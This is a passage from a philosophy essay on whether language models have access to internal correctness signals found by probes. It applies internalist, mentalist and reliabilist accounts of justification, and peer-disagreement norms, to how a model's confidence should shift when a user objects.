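The best case for access is that the signal is inside the model, the model uses it, and the model could report it under the right conditions. Inga's memory of the museum's address has the same features before she recalls it, and most internalists count that memory among her reasons. If Cacioli is right that poor confidence reports are a routing problem, the model's information may also resemble the repressed beliefs that Stich was willing to count as beliefs.

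Each claim has experimental support, but for different signals. The information that best predicts correctness comes from probes on the answer, and researchers have not shown that models use it. The signal that Gemma uses is closer to a readiness to stand by its answer. The signal that training most clearly connects to reports is uncertainty between answer options, not correctness. The comparison with Inga needs a single signal with all three features, and no experiment has yet shown this for a signal of correctness.

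Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, denies that models have any access of this kind. Hila argues that they reliably pass on information that people have already justified, but cannot access the reasons that support it, because that would require representing to themselves the conditions under which they learn. This may be right about reasons in general, but doubting one answer requires less. A person, for example, can have good reason to distrust a memory without knowing how memory works.

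### The brain-scan objection

Herrmann and Levinstein compare a probe to a researcher who uses a brain scan to infer whether a person believes a claim. They use the comparison to explain probes, but it also suggests an objection to counting unreported information as access. Suppose a neurologist scans Ann while she answers hundreds of quiz questions, marks her answers, and trains a classifier to predict from the scans which answers are right. Ann then says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the classifier gives her a 30% chance of being right. Ann has no new reason to doubt her answer until the neurologist tells her the result.

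A language model is in Ann's position. The researcher supplied the labels, fitted the 4,096 weights and computed the score, all outside the model. The activation pattern existed before that, but nothing had established that it indicated a likely error. An accessibilist can conclude that the 30% was never one of the model's reasons.

The objection is convincing about the score, but it doesn't settle whether the model had access to whatever the score reflects. Inga's memory of the museum's address would be no less accessible to her if a scanner could also detect it. An outsider may need labels to find a state that its owner can access easily. Access depends on whether a later part of the model's own computation responds to the same pattern as a sign of error.

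Goldstein and Levinstein note that newer methods find structure in activations without labels for a chosen property. Sparse autoencoders, for example, break activations into many simpler features. This partly answers the worry that the structure comes from the probe rather than the model. But finding which features go with wrong answers still requires answers already marked right or wrong.

The objection is therefore strong when only a probe can decode the signal, but much weaker once an intervention shows that the model's decisions or reports depend on it.

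### Who the believer is

"The model" could refer to the network, whose weights are the same in every conversation; to a single run of the network on a particular text; or to the assistant, the character that the network presents to the user. Information internal to one of these may be external to another.

Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two runs of the same network can therefore reach different degrees of belief about the same question.

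Activations exist only during a run, so it matters whether we attribute beliefs to the network or to a single run. The network has at most a disposition to produce the signal, much as a sleeping person has beliefs. Within a single run, the signal is clearly internal, and the computation for later tokens can use it through attention. But many experiments ask for a confidence rating in a new run, with the earlier answer copied into the prompt, so the new run is assessing another run's answer.

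It is harder to say whether the assistant, as distinct from the network, has access to unreported information. If the assistant is a character whose mind consists of what it would say and do, a signal that never affects its words or choices is not part of that mind. The network could then carry information that the assistant lacks, just as a novelist may know that a character is mistaken without giving the character any reason for doubt.

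The single run suits the tests of access best because it can contain the answer, the signal and the report. On that reading, the question is whether information computed early in a conversation is available to the later computation that writes the rating.

### A probe reading in the prompt

A developer could avoid the problem of access by adding the probe's reading to the conversation, for example, "A probe gives your last answer a 30% chance of being right." The reading would then be ordinary evidence for the model, like a blood test result for a patient. Its weight would depend on the probe's record on similar questions, so the developer should supply that too.

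This would not show that the model had access to the signal earlier, just as a friend's account of the dinner would not show that Nour had access to the cues. The sentence would be just as informative to a second model assessing the first model's answer, so the information no longer depends on any special relation the first model has to itself.

Hofweber and colleagues think it is still unclear what counts as evidence for a language model, since models lack perception that connects them to the world, so they do not apply rules for updating on evidence to current models. A sentence in the prompt can still change what a model writes, and developers can test whether that change is in the right direction and of a sensible size.

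### When a user disagrees

Unreported information matters in practice when a user objects to an answer. Philosophers ask how much a person should change their view when an epistemic peer, someone about equally likely to be right, disagrees. Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, argues that this depends partly on how confident the person is justified in being and partly on what they know about their own epistemic situation. She rejects the views that a person can always hold firm and that they must always give way.

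In *Disagreeing with Confidence*, Besong explains the second factor with Lackey's examples. People often know that they are not exhausted or suffering side effects from medication, but they rarely know this about someone who disagrees with them. So someone who has eaten at the same restaurant for 15 years can keep their belief about where it is when a friend disagrees, because something is more likely to be wrong with the friend.

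Besong argues that this can justify too much stubbornness. In the example, Keith sees a man steal a library book, recognises him as Tom Grabit, a student, and calls out his name, and the man runs. Keith's colleague Terence replies that Tom had said he would be thousands of miles away, and that Tom has an identical twin. Keith was highly justified in believing the thief was Tom, and he knows more about his own condition than about Terence's. He should still become less confident, because the reasons Terence gives matter as well as how reliable each of them is.

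Lackey and Besong are concerned with people. To extend the norm to a model, suppose a user objects without giving a reason, and that this user objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If the objection is independent of whatever produced the starting estimate, then

odds of being right after the objection = odds before × (0.2 / 0.8)

The odds of being right are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. In both cases below, the user objects to the model's answer, which is "Sydney" in the first case and "Canberra" in the second.

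| Case | Starting estimate | Chance of being right after the objection |
|---|---|---|
| "Sydney", from stated confidence | 95% | 83% |
| "Sydney", from the probe | 30% | 10% |
| "Canberra", from stated confidence | 60% | 27% |
| "Canberra", from the probe | 90% | 69% |

In both cases, the choice of starting estimate determines whether the model should keep its answer. An observer who has both figures and knows the probe is better calibrated on such questions should use the probe's estimate. Whether the model itself is justified in keeping its answer depends on the theory of justification.

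For an accessibilist, the probe's figure doesn't count in either case. In the "Sydney" case, the model still isn't entitled to hold firm at 95%, because that figure also needs accessible support. Besong suggests that confidence that exceeds one's justification gives no grounds for standing firm. The model should keep "Sydney" only if it can produce a good reason for it, such as a source in the conversation. In the "Canberra" case, the accessible grounds may support no more than 60%, so the model should give way, even though its answer is right.

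A mentalist who counts the correctness signal as the right kind of mental state reaches different verdicts. On this view, the model has a reason to give up "Sydney" and a reason to keep "Canberra". But a model can have a justification without using it. Besong suggests that a person's hesitation may partly defeat a belief that their evidence supports more strongly. By that reasoning, the model has enough support to stand by "Canberra" but is not well placed to do so while its actual confidence is only 60%. A mentalist who doesn't count the signal must judge both cases by the model's other mental states.

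A reliabilist judges an answer by how often the process behind it produces true beliefs, which depends on how the process is described. If the process is "answering when the activations look like this", it is right 30% of the time for "Sydney" and 90% of the time for "Canberra", so the model should give up the first answer and keep the second. If the process is "answering questions about capitals", both answers are equally justified. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and a probe sharpens it by dividing a model's answers into ever narrower groups.

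Lackey's second factor would be especially important for a model with access to the signal. A sign that its own recall has failed is information about its epistemic situation, comparable to a person's knowledge that they are exhausted, and would give the model a reason to doubt itself before doubting the user.

### Signs of error and signs of success

The human cases give limited support to the idea that an unreported sign of error can defeat a justification even if an unreported sign of success cannot provide one. On Feldman and Conee's account, Sally's reason for doubt no longer defeats her justification once she forgets the tabloid. Besong's partial defeater is a person's actual hesitation, which a model that states 95% confidence does not show.

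The case of the biased juror provides a better argument. Jones may have good evidence and still reach his verdict in a bad way because of a bias he cannot detect. But if he lacked evidence, nothing equally undetectable to him could make up for it. Similarly, if a model answers "Sydney" only because the word often appears near "Australia", its answer is badly founded whether or not the model can detect this.

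When a low probe score accompanies a badly founded answer, the fault lies in how the model reached the answer, and the activation pattern only lets a probe detect it. A low score gives whoever reads it evidence of a defect in that process, and a high score gives them evidence that the process was sound. For an accessibilist, a defect can make the answer badly founded, but a sound process cannot supply grounds that the model lacks. This difference depends on the process itself, so it would exist even if no one had ever trained a probe.

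A developer could still have good reason to treat low and high scores differently. The software could withdraw answers with low scores without adding assurances to answers with high ones, because a confident error usually harms the user more than an unnecessary warning does. The developer can base this policy on the probe's record and the harm mistakes cause, without taking a view on what the model is justified in believing.
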